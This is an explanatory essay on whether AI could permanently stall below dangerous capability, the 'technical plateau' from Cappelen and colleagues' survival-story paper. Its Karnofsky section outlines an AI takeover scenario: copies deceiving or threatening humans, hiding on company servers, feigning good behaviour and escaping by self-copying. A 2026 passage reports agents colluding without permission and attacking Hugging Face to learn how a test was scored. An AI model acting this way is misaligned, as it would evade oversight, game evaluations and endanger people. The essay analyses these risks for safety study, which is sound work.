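# The technical plateau: whether AI could stall for good below the level that threatens humanity

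## What the technical plateau claims

A technical plateau is a future in which scientific barriers keep artificial intelligence (AI) from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Nobody would need to ban AI research or make dangerous systems safe, because researchers would never work out how to build such systems. The definition comes from *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*.

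### The argument and the ways out of it

Most of the literature on the subject describes how AI might destroy humanity, and sceptics answer that such accounts are speculative. Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity would survive, on the ground that a confident expectation of survival also rests on assumptions about the future. They start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful.
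2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If both premises are true, AI will destroy humanity. A survival story is an account of how at least one of them fails. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, defines a survival story more strictly, as a proposition that cannot be true together with both premises.

Cappelen and colleagues describe four such stories. In the technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In the cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable extremely powerful AI that has destructive goals.

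Of the four stories, the technical plateau requires the least action. If it is true, safety research can turn to lesser harms, such as AI systems that malfunction, spread misinformation or leave people enfeebled. A mistaken belief in it would be dangerous, because a government that counted on the plateau would have little reason to prepare the precautions that the other three stories depend on.

### What would count as a plateau

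The technical plateau requires the science of building extremely powerful AI to stay too difficult for a very long time. Cappelen and colleagues use a time frame of a few thousand years, though they add that their challenges could also apply to shorter periods. By "extremely powerful" they mean AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. On their definition, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its numbers fall drastically for thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own lives. Humanity still survives if AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom.

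They also require a technical plateau to rule out both AI that could destroy humanity on its own initiative and AI that a terrorist group could use to do so. Even a perfectly obedient system would therefore break the plateau if the wrong owner could use it to destroy humanity.

The claim does not cover some disasters in which AI plays a part. A modest AI system might give an already very strong terrorist organisation the little extra ability it needs to cause one. Cappelen and colleagues allow that one could attribute this to a cause other than AI. They mention another case in their replies to critics, which the journal published in December 2025. The United States and China might stumble into nuclear war over an AI race without either of them building a powerful system, and a technical plateau would not prevent that.

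A judge of the claim therefore has three things to check:

- there is a barrier in the science itself;
- the barrier lies below the level at which AI becomes dangerous;
- the barrier lasts.

A real or imagined stall can easily pass some of these checks and fail another. One example is the "AI winter", which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains as a period of reduced funding and interest in AI. The field went through such periods in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Progress slowed while AI systems were nowhere near dangerous, but funding and interest returned and the stalls ended.

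If a law of nature limited every AI system to the ability of a competent human, AI progress would face a permanent barrier. That barrier might still be too high to protect humanity, because developers can copy software, and millions of human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons could be a threat through sheer numbers (the paper's term for this is supernumerosity).

In a third case, a worldwide treaty freezes AI at a harmless level for three thousand years. Humanity is safe for as long as the time frame requires, but this is a cultural plateau rather than a technical one, because the science would have permitted more capable AI. The difficulty of the science is therefore no reassurance to anyone who doubts that a treaty would last that long.

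Checking that AI has stalled below the dangerous level is harder than it looks. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, argues that ordinary AI systems used throughout politics, the economy and the armed forces could slowly make these institutions less resilient, until a shock brings them down together. Banks became fragile in a similar way before the financial crisis. If so, limits on what any one system can do would not remove the danger.

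Cappelen and colleagues answer by appealing to the definition. If fairly weak AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years, there was never a technical plateau, because the AI was powerful enough to cause extinction over that time. The reply is consistent, but it makes whether a system is "extremely powerful" depend on how widely people use it and for how long, so testing the system alone could not show that the world has reached a safe plateau.

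### When the barrier is money or custom

It is not obvious that a shortage of funds, as in the AI winters, is a scientific barrier. Cappelen and colleagues argue in a note that scientific progress is partly cultural, because it depends on investment, talent and suitable norms as well as facts about algorithms. If AI research faltered for lack of funding, or because of norms in the machine learning community, one could call the result a technical plateau or a cultural one. They leave the choice to the reader and hold that their challenges to the two plateaus would still apply to such mixed cases.

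They estimate the chance of each survival story on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed, so a mixed case adds to the chance of survival once, wherever it is placed, and for their purposes they are right not to mind which story it falls under. Someone who wants to know whether a stall will last has more reason to separate a stall caused by the limits of algorithms from one caused by lack of funds. What algorithms can do doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but investors and researchers change their minds, and a single impressive result can bring the money back. A stall from lack of funds therefore belongs with the bans on the check for duration.

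### How developers train a large language model

Most proposed barriers concern one kind of system, the large language model, which is the basis of ChatGPT and of most leading AI since about 2020. Such a model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. According to Cappelen and colleagues, a large file of weights determines a model's identity.

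The network's weights start out random. Developers gather an enormous quantity of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes an error, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, about 0.69 for 0.5, and zero for 1. The program works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar and geography, to the extent that it does, because they help it predict text, and nobody writes them in.

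A second stage of training makes this predictor useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the program adjusts the weights to make answers of that kind more likely. More recently, developers have trained models on many problems with checkable solutions, mainly in mathematics and programming, strengthening whatever led to correct ones. This matters for the question of data because the model produces the material it learns from.

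Three things go into the process, and each contributes something different.

Compute is the quantity of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the main stage of training there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

The six comes from the operations each token requires, which are about two per weight when the network makes its prediction and about four more when the program works out the corrections. A network with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. More compute allows a larger network, more text, or both. Compute comes from special chips that are scarce and very difficult to manufacture. Developers also use compute after training, when the finished model works through a problem at length before it answers.

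The training data determine which patterns a network can learn. If a developer keeps enlarging the network but trains it on the same text, it increasingly memorises the examples and learns less that applies to new ones.

Algorithms are the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the procedure for the later stages of training. They determine how much ability a given amount of compute and data will yield. A better algorithm reaches the same loss with fewer operations, so finding one is much like buying more chips.

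Researchers have found that a model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, falls in a regular way as compute, data and network size grow. The formulas they fit to this pattern are called scaling laws. These laws don't predict what a model with a lower loss will be able to do, such as whether it can plan a long project, and much of the dispute about plateaus is over that question.

The three inputs can also partly replace one another. A shortage of text matters less if a model can learn from problems it has solved itself, and a shortage of chips matters less if someone finds a more efficient method. Anyone arguing for a plateau therefore has to show both that one input will run short and that the other two cannot make up the difference.

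### What the authors conclude

Cappelen and colleagues raise three challenges to the technical plateau. First, AI systems of roughly human ability could do AI research themselves, so that each improvement speeds the next (recursive self-improvement). This might lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Second, even without superintelligence, systems of roughly human ability could threaten humanity's survival. Third, there is good evidence that such systems are on the way, chiefly from scaling laws and the new abilities that appear as models grow.

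They also report two replies from defenders of the plateau, and do not try to refute either. One is that larger language models will never learn to plan, so human-level AI needs a fundamentally new design. The other is that human text is running short and models will fail to learn from text that other models wrote. They observe that both replies may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia.

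For the plateau to last three thousand years, present methods must fail and so must every method that anyone tries afterwards, and neither reply gives a reason to expect that. Over thirty years the replies are much stronger, and the remark about millennia does not weaken them. How strong the case against the plateau seems will therefore depend partly on which period the reader has in mind.

The paper holds that the technical plateau faces significant challenges, but it doesn't estimate the plateau's probability. The figures it includes for the plateau, from 0.05 to 0.9, belong to imaginary characters who illustrate a method of calculation. It rejects only one set of figures as inappropriate, that of a "strong optimist" who gives each of the four stories a 0.9 chance. Strictly speaking, this leaves room for someone to be that confident about the technical plateau alone and doubtful about the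 rest.

Svarc points out that Cappelen and colleagues never define a "significant challenge". He infers that a significant challenge to a story should show that it is unreasonable to give that story a probability of 0.9 or more, and in his view their objections to alignment do not show this. Cappelen and colleagues respond that they meant those objections only as reasons to think alignment is less likely to succeed, not as proof that it will fail. They do not explicitly say the same about the technical plateau, but none of their three challenges to it amounts to a proof either.

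## Setting the level AI would have to stay below

Many people picture dangerous AI as a machine cleverer than any human, and they would put the safe level just below that point. The best-known argument, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, supports this view. He imagines a system that redesigns itself, breaks into computers around the world, manipulates people, plans better than they do and invents cheap weapons that overpower their armies. If progress stopped just short of such powers, the danger he describes would not arise.

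Human-level AI could still threaten humanity through the number of copies running, and weaker AI could do so through the people who use it or the institutions that come to depend on it. The safe level is therefore lower than the popular picture suggests. It also changes with how many copies people run, who gets hold of them and what people put them in charge of.

### Danger from numbers

Cappelen and colleagues briefly make the argument from supernumerosity. They imagine that humans have put millions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which are about as capable as people across most intellectual work, in control of weapons and much of the economy. The danger they foresee is strategic competition between humans and these systems.

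Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had worked out a fuller version in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AI systems that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He supposes that, for some reason, they set out together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they would win.

He leaves aside whether they would want to, and someone judging the plateau can do the same, because a technical plateau is a claim about what AI can do. If hostile human-level systems would win, human-level systems are already extremely powerful in the relevant sense, and humanity's survival would depend on their goals or on human oversight.

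The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system already has the hardware to run a great many copies.

### Counting the copies

Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation a human-level system would need. He assumes 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. Then:

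10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

10¹⁶ seconds ÷ 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year ≈ 300 million years

The computation used for training would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts this at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. Counting each copy as one worker understates their labour. A copy needs no sleep and could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with perhaps 2,000 for a full-time employee, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees.

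The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs to run, and Karnofsky chose a figure about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate with the same training run gives about 30 million copies. He points out that using the report's central assumptions for everything would raise the number again, because they also call for a larger training run.

Training runs so far have been much smaller. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known run trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy, that is enough computation to run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of one very large company. If the training took three months, the same machines could then run about 630,000 copies at once. Grok 4 is not a human-level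 worker, and nobody measured the 10¹⁴ figure on it, so these numbers only show what hardware of that size could support if a human-level model needed only that much computation.

Counting chips gives a rough check. According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, developers commonly train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. A developer that trained a model on 40,000 chips and reused them to run it, at 40 chips per instance, could run a thousand instances. But one instance usually serves many users at once, and if each handled a hundred conversations, the model could hold 100,000 conversations at the same time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the number of copies in the millions.

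The estimates also shrink if a model does well only by computing at length before it answers. According to GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, each copy then needs more hardware, so a developer can run fewer copies and the first human-level systems cost more. If every copy needed a hundred times as much hardware, Karnofsky's 300 million would fall to 3 million, and the 160,000 to 1,600.

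AI could conceivably plateau at human-level systems that cost too much to run in dangerous numbers, but past price trends count against this. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of those rates, a system that cost a hundred times too much would become affordable in a little over two years. The trend might not hold for human-level systems, but anyone who expects high running costs to prevent the threat for good has to explain why prices would stop falling and never resume.

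### From population to power

A few hundred thousand copies working remotely could not overpower eight billion people, and no one has worked out how many would be enough. Karnofsky argues that their number would grow, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Many would have the skills of scientists, software engineers or financial traders, and their combined economy might come to match the human one. He compares them to a population of highly skilled humans, about as large as Earth's, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet from another planet.

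Karnofsky grants that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, and says that the AIs would need property out of reach of a shutdown. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and have these allies rent servers and buy land. They might also take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work. They would mostly behave until they were ready, as a population does before a revolution, so there might be few warning signs.

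Rivalry between companies would not help much if AIs with different owners cooperated. Keeping the number of copies small would not be enough either, because a single system that escaped could rent computers and copy itself onto them while looking like a group of people running a trading business.

Karnofsky calls these details speculative, and each step could fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raises a more general doubt, arguing that human power comes mostly from belonging to a society and only a little from individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius could achieve almost nothing, while a person today can do a great deal because they have inherited knowledge and technology, a job, an income and legal rights. AI systems can probably absorb the knowledge, and Grace guesses they would do so better than people, but they would get the rest only if people gave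 it to them. If AI systems do most of the world's intellectual work while their owners collect the proceeds, the systems may gain little power.

Grace also points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the ablest scientists of the century, among them, so she would not expect one machine somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo whole societies. This is a good argument against fearing a single system, but it supports Karnofsky's argument from numbers, since several hundred million AI workers would be a society. Grace allows that many AI systems together might make great progress and, in the long run, might take power.

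Her point about pay and legal rights is harder to answer. Karnofsky's AIs have to take resources from their owners or hide them, and it is unknown whether they could do so at scale. In Cappelen and colleagues' version, humans have already put AIs in control, so the AIs would not need to do either.

The disagreement is largely about how much control people will give AI. If they kept human-level AI away from weapons, bank accounts and high office, AI could perhaps reach that level without much danger. But that safety would depend on people keeping to their choice for as long as the AI existed, and a technical plateau is supposed to work whatever they choose. To remove the danger from numbers by itself, the plateau would have to stop AI before it became good enough that companies and armies wanted to hand over control. That point probably comes before AGI, since a system can be worth putting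 in charge of a factory or a drone fleet without matching people at everything.

### Danger from users

Even weaker AI could be dangerous if it gave a group that wants to kill a great many people the one piece of knowledge or skill it lacked. The less a group lacks, the weaker the AI it would need, so the safe level depends on the abilities of the world's most capable malicious group as well as on the AI itself.

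Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described in Scientific American what extinction would take. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) he reports on a three-person team that set out from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. They examined how AI might use three known dangers:

- Nuclear weapons would probably fall short. Even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads, people live too far apart for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.
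- Pathogens could plausibly do it. The team thought that someone could probably design a combination that killed nearly everyone infected, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- Ordinary global warming would not, though a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable.

The team concluded that AI acting by itself would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after human society had collapsed. A human group seeking extinction would already have the objective, could act physically, and would have some ability to keep its plans secret. Misuse therefore requires less capable AI than a takeover does, although the group would still have to reach the last survivors.

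Vermeer's team counted only complete extinction, while *AI Survival Stories* uses a more demanding definition of survival. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Whether such an attack would count as near-extinction depends on how fast the population recovered, and so on how well the survivors farmed, because the definition requires numbers to stay drastically low for thousands of years. Growing by 1 per cent a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 900 years. At 0.1 per cent, which is closer to growth before industrialisation, it would take more than 9,000.

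A modest AI system might push an already strong terrorist organisation over the threshold. Cappelen and colleagues think it matters little whether the resulting disaster counts as caused by AI, because their method of estimating the chance of destruction can also include other catastrophic risks.

That is true of the total risk. But to judge how much protection a stall would give, a better test is whether the group would have failed without the AI. If so, the AI was above the safe level for the world it was in, even if its abilities looked modest in laboratory tests.

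Some researchers think systems well short of AGI already give this kind of help. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the common view that making biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people cannot learn from written instructions. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and warn that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. The case shows that one determined person can do complex technical work, but growing a virus takes different skills from making an explosive, and the case only weakly supports a claim about extinction. It does suggest that a group's lack of practical skill may be less of an obstacle than developers assume.

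### Danger that builds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a terrorist attack or an AI takeover, ends humanity or ruins its prospects beyond recovery. An accumulative risk is that smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

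She explains the process through systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. One AI system makes an error, others build on its output, and the error grows as it spreads. It may also return to its source and grow again with each round. Similarly, a small trading mistake can set off a chain of automated trades, or one failed power station can overload the rest of a grid. Past a certain threshold, a small shock can change the whole system abruptly. Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the armed forces, which depend on each other closely enough for trouble in one to spread to the others.

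In her illustration, set in 2040, public information contains so much faked material that rational debate is nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has made citizens cautious about what they do and say, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

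The story has no superintelligence, but its AI is close to AGI. New jobs don't appear because AI systems maintain and improve themselves and even do creative work. The scenario therefore gives good reason to think that danger can come without a takeover, but weaker reason to think that it can come from systems like those of the early 2020s.

Vredenburgh uses this distinction to object to the model of Cappelen and colleagues, in which humanity is safe and needs no further layer of protection if technical limits prevent both very capable AI and very large numbers of reasonably intelligent AIs. She argues that this holds only for decisive risks, since institutions may keep slowly losing resilience after the technology stops improving.

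In Vredenburgh's comparison with the banks, decades of deregulation had led them to hold less cash. As long as a bank that ran short could borrow from others, failures did not prompt stricter rules, and the weakness went unnoticed until reserves were too low everywhere. After the crisis, central banks adopted stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks societies need similar ways to measure their vulnerability to AI, and a technical plateau would not provide them.

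Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years was never on a plateau. This makes it true by definition that AI cannot reach a technical plateau and then destroy humanity. Some may object to that, but it is no more a fault than the fact that a safe dose of a medicine never kills the patient. A survival story is supposed to guarantee survival, and whether a plateau will happen remains a question about the world.

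This definition makes the evidence harder to use. A forecaster who shows that AI progress will probably stop at a particular level must also show that AI at that level is harmless, even after centuries of use by everyone who wants it, before concluding that there will be a technical plateau. If, purely for illustration, the chance of the stall is 0.5 and the chance that the stalled technology is harmless is 0.6, the chance of a technical plateau is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Arguments about chips, data and algorithms help estimate only the chance of the stall.

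The paper also treats similar cases differently. When modest AI assists a strong terrorist group, it lets the reader attribute the disaster to another cause. When modest AI weakens institutions until they collapse, it counts the AI as powerful enough to have caused the extinction. The test used for the terrorist group, whether humanity would have survived without the AI, gives the same result in both cases. That test also sets a low bar for counting AI as powerful enough to cause extinction. If existing kinds of AI could bring about a collapse through long and widespread use, AI has already passed the safe level, and no later stall could count as a technical plateau. The probability of a plateau therefore cannot be higher than the probability that existing kinds of AI could not cause such a collapse.

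There are reasons to think it is false, at least for extinction. Karnofsky points out that civilisation went through two world wars and enormous changes in communication and ways of life without seeming to come close to collapse. Vermeer's estimate that a few thousand survivors could revive the species is also evidence against a slow decline ending in extinction. Neither point is much reassurance about the loss of autonomy, which Cappelen and colleagues also count as a failure to survive, because a population can recover its numbers without regaining control of its institutions.

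Vredenburgh would widen the definition further to include a future in which people survive with very low average wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition excludes such a future, but they doubt it is likely. They reason that either humans and AIs coexist or one side controls the other, and that lasting misery would seem to require AIs that were in control and intended it. An AI that reduced people to subsistence to take their resources would have the same motive to drive them to extinction.

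That reasoning fits AIs that act as rivals better than it fits the accumulative case, in which people may keep control of the machines but still be badly off because of unemployment, distrust and failing institutions that nobody planned. If such a future counts as a disaster, the safe level is even lower.

### How near systems stood in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, developers had rated some of their models above their own danger thresholds. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and limited access to its full abilities to a small group of testers. Breaking into computers is on Bostrom's list of superhuman powers, and the AIs Karnofsky describes rely on security holes to find a place to hide.

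A model that is very good at hacking still doesn't meet most of Vermeer's four requirements. It might take over some of the physical systems that create a threat, but skill at hacking doesn't give it the goal of causing human extinction or the means to keep running without people. The designation does rule out a plateau below the level at which AI endangers computer systems, so any plateau that keeps humanity safe now has to come from barriers to other abilities.

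Anthropic's finding for Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, is a closer guide to misuse. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The pathogens in Vermeer's extinction scenario would have to be specially designed, so help with them would fall under CB-2. On Anthropic's assessment, AI could still stall before this danger came within reach, but the only room left was between the two thresholds. That assessment is a company's judgement of its own product, and it covers one model at one moment.

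In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks in biology, some with language models and some with only the internet. The models did not significantly raise the share who completed the whole sequence. Their advice evidently did not make beginners competent in the laboratory, which leaves more room for a plateau than Brent and McKelvey suggest. But the models dated from mid-2025, and a trial of this size can easily miss a modest effect. Beginners are also the wrong group to study if the worry is a well-funded team that lacks one step.

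In the July incident, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. They were supposed to be working in isolation but communicated with each other without permission. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

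Seven hundred agents trying to better understand a scoring program are very far from a population seeking to overthrow humanity. They attacked one company, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it discovered what they had done. But Karnofsky had to suppose that AIs would coordinate with each other against people's wishes, and these agents did so with the abilities they already had. If AI stalled at that level, the same thing could still happen with far more copies, and whether a larger group would be dangerous depends on what people have connected it to by then.

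## Whether machine intelligence has a ceiling in principle

A theorem or law of physics that kept machines below the dangerous level would be the most reliable barrier. Chip shortages end and engineers find better methods, but a limit in principle would be permanent. Philosophers and scientists have proposed such limits since at least the 1960s. Some of their arguments fail. Others may be correct, but they apply to only one kind of machine or set the limit too high to protect anyone.

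### Whether "more intelligent" means anything

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the thought that superintelligence is not even a coherent idea. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already examined the objection, which has three steps:

1. Intelligence consists of many capacities, such as learning, reasoning, language use and creativity.
2. No single quantity sums them up, or if one does, gains in separate capacities may not add up to a gain in it.
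3. "More intelligent than humans" therefore has no definite meaning, and neither does a series of ever more intelligent machines.

The second step is plausible for machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can give a person a single score. Abilities need not go together in the same way in a computer.

Chalmers answers by avoiding the word "intelligence". He compares systems on particular capacities, such as programming or a specific kind of reasoning, and asks which capacities increase together, which he calls a substantive open question.

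The question of a technical plateau doesn't depend on the word "intelligence" either. A machine that broke into computers, planned campaigns and designed pathogens better than any person would be dangerous even if nobody could combine its skills into one score. The objection doesn't address whether those particular skills have a ceiling, which it would have to establish to show that humanity is safe.

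Some sceptics hold a related view, that intelligence is a messy collection of rules of thumb, each suited to one task. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that a machine that mastered human rules of thumb would still be dangerous. That seems right, but if there is no general method, developers might have to build each skill separately, which would take longer.

Cappelen and colleagues also mention Bostrom's answer, which defines superintelligence by speed alone. He imagines a being that has the same thoughts as a human but computes them a trillion times faster. It would get through a century of thinking in about three thousandths of a second. Even at a million times human speed, a thousand years of thought would take under nine hours. Speed is a single, measurable quantity, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

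Chalmers distinguishes speed from quality of thought, as does Hutter (2012) in *Can Intelligence Explode*. A mediocre mathematician given a million years might still miss a proof that a great one would find in a week. A very fast mind would also spend most of its time waiting for the physical world, because bacteria take hours to grow in a dish and a factory takes weeks to deliver an order. Speed would help most with work done entirely on computers, such as hacking, software and planning. One system running at a thousand times human speed could do roughly as much of that work as a thousand human-speed copies, which would have to brief one another.

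Even if AI could never think better than humans, it could still become dangerous by thinking faster or by running in large numbers.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are fixed lists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. For any such system that contains no contradiction and can express basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence, G, which amounts to the claim that the system cannot prove G. If the system proved G, it would have proved a falsehood. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

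The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against machine minds in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994):

1. Whatever a computer can prove, some formal system can prove.
2. That system has a sentence G that the computer cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something the computer cannot, and the same reasoning works against every computer.

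The third step is the weak one. The mathematician can see only that G is true if the system contains no contradiction, and the computer can prove that too. To assert G outright, the mathematician must know that the system is consistent, which nobody could check for a system complicated enough to match a human mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, before Lucas published.

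Mathematicians also misjudge much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built his theory of arithmetic on axioms that seemed sound to him until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A machine that made mistakes as people do would not be a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem would not limit it.

Chalmers has a reply that holds even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers. Penrose believes that the brain is a physical mechanism that exploits quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers could in principle build artificial devices that exploit the same processes. Attacking a power grid also doesn't require the ability to recognise the truth of Gödel sentences.

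### Skills that nobody can write down as rules

When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers were trying to write down the facts and rules that people use when they think. Dreyfus argued that people don't mainly think that way. A learner driver follows rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without consulting rules. Writing more rules would not help, because a person also has to know which rules matter when, and a rule for that would need another rule to say when it applied. Dreyfus thought people avoid this endless chain of rules because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime among other people, which make some things stand out as relevant.

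Dreyfus's argument was a good criticism of the research of its day, and programs built on written rules did turn out to be brittle. But as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanism that works below the level of symbols, as networks of simple connected units do. Large language models are networks of this sort, so his argument about rules does not apply to them.

In a 1988 essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart welcomed the return of neural networks but suspected that a network could generalise as people do only if it had a human-like body and human needs. This is a testable prediction about one way of building networks. It doesn't set a limit in principle, because engineers can also build bodies.

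### The argument from complex systems

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a 2022 book by Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith, makes a broader claim:

1. A computer can only execute mathematical models, so to match human intelligence it would need an adequate model of the human mind or of something equivalent.
2. The mind depends on the brain and body, which form a complex system. Its parts change over time, its behaviour depends on context and history, and small differences can grow into large ones.
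3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, over short periods or under narrow conditions.
4. No computer will therefore match human intelligence.

They apply this to conversation, arguing that each remark changes what the speakers might say next, so past conversations are not a fair sample of future ones, and a machine trained on them will go wrong.

The third step is largely true of prediction. No one can forecast the weather for a particular day three months ahead, but a weather simulation run for three months still produces realistic storms and calms. Similarly, a machine only has to give one of many good answers, not predict what a particular person will say.

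The first step is also doubtful. Aeroplanes fly without modelling birds, and a machine could have an ability without modelling how humans do it. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that every way of giving a machine the ability requires modelling a system too complex for mathematics.

Recent evidence also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's point about conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Because the conversations were so short, Landgrebe and Smith could still be right about long, open-ended ones. Their limit on prediction would apply to a superintelligent planner too, but human planners face the same limit, so it gives people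 no special protection.

### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go further and offer a mathematical proof. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could have it in principle. What they deny is that anyone could produce such a machine in practice by learning from data.

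They imagine an engineer with perfect data on human behaviour and a free choice of learning method. The data consist of pairs, each a situation *s* and a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. For each situation, a set of behaviours Bₛ, out of all possible behaviours B, counts as human-like. The engineer has to find a program A, of limited size, that meets a very low standard:

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

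The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If 4 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, the program has to be right slightly more than 0.4 per cent of the time. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it must not shrink too fast as *n*, the length of a situation's description, increases. The engineer only has to succeed with some small but not negligible probability.

The proof uses another problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of data, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of a given size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Telling them apart sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard, which means that nearly all experts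 believe no fast method exists. The proof then runs:

1. Suppose there is a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give it the data from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh data, repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, the labels are predictable, and if it doesn't, they are not.
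5. This would be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, so there can be no fast method for learning human-like behaviour.

If each extra bit in the description of a situation doubled the work, a 300-bit description, which is less than forty characters of ordinary text, would require about 10⁹⁰ steps. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind, or like a substantial part of one, such as language or reasoning. They regard systems that appear human-like as decoys that rigorous tests will expose.

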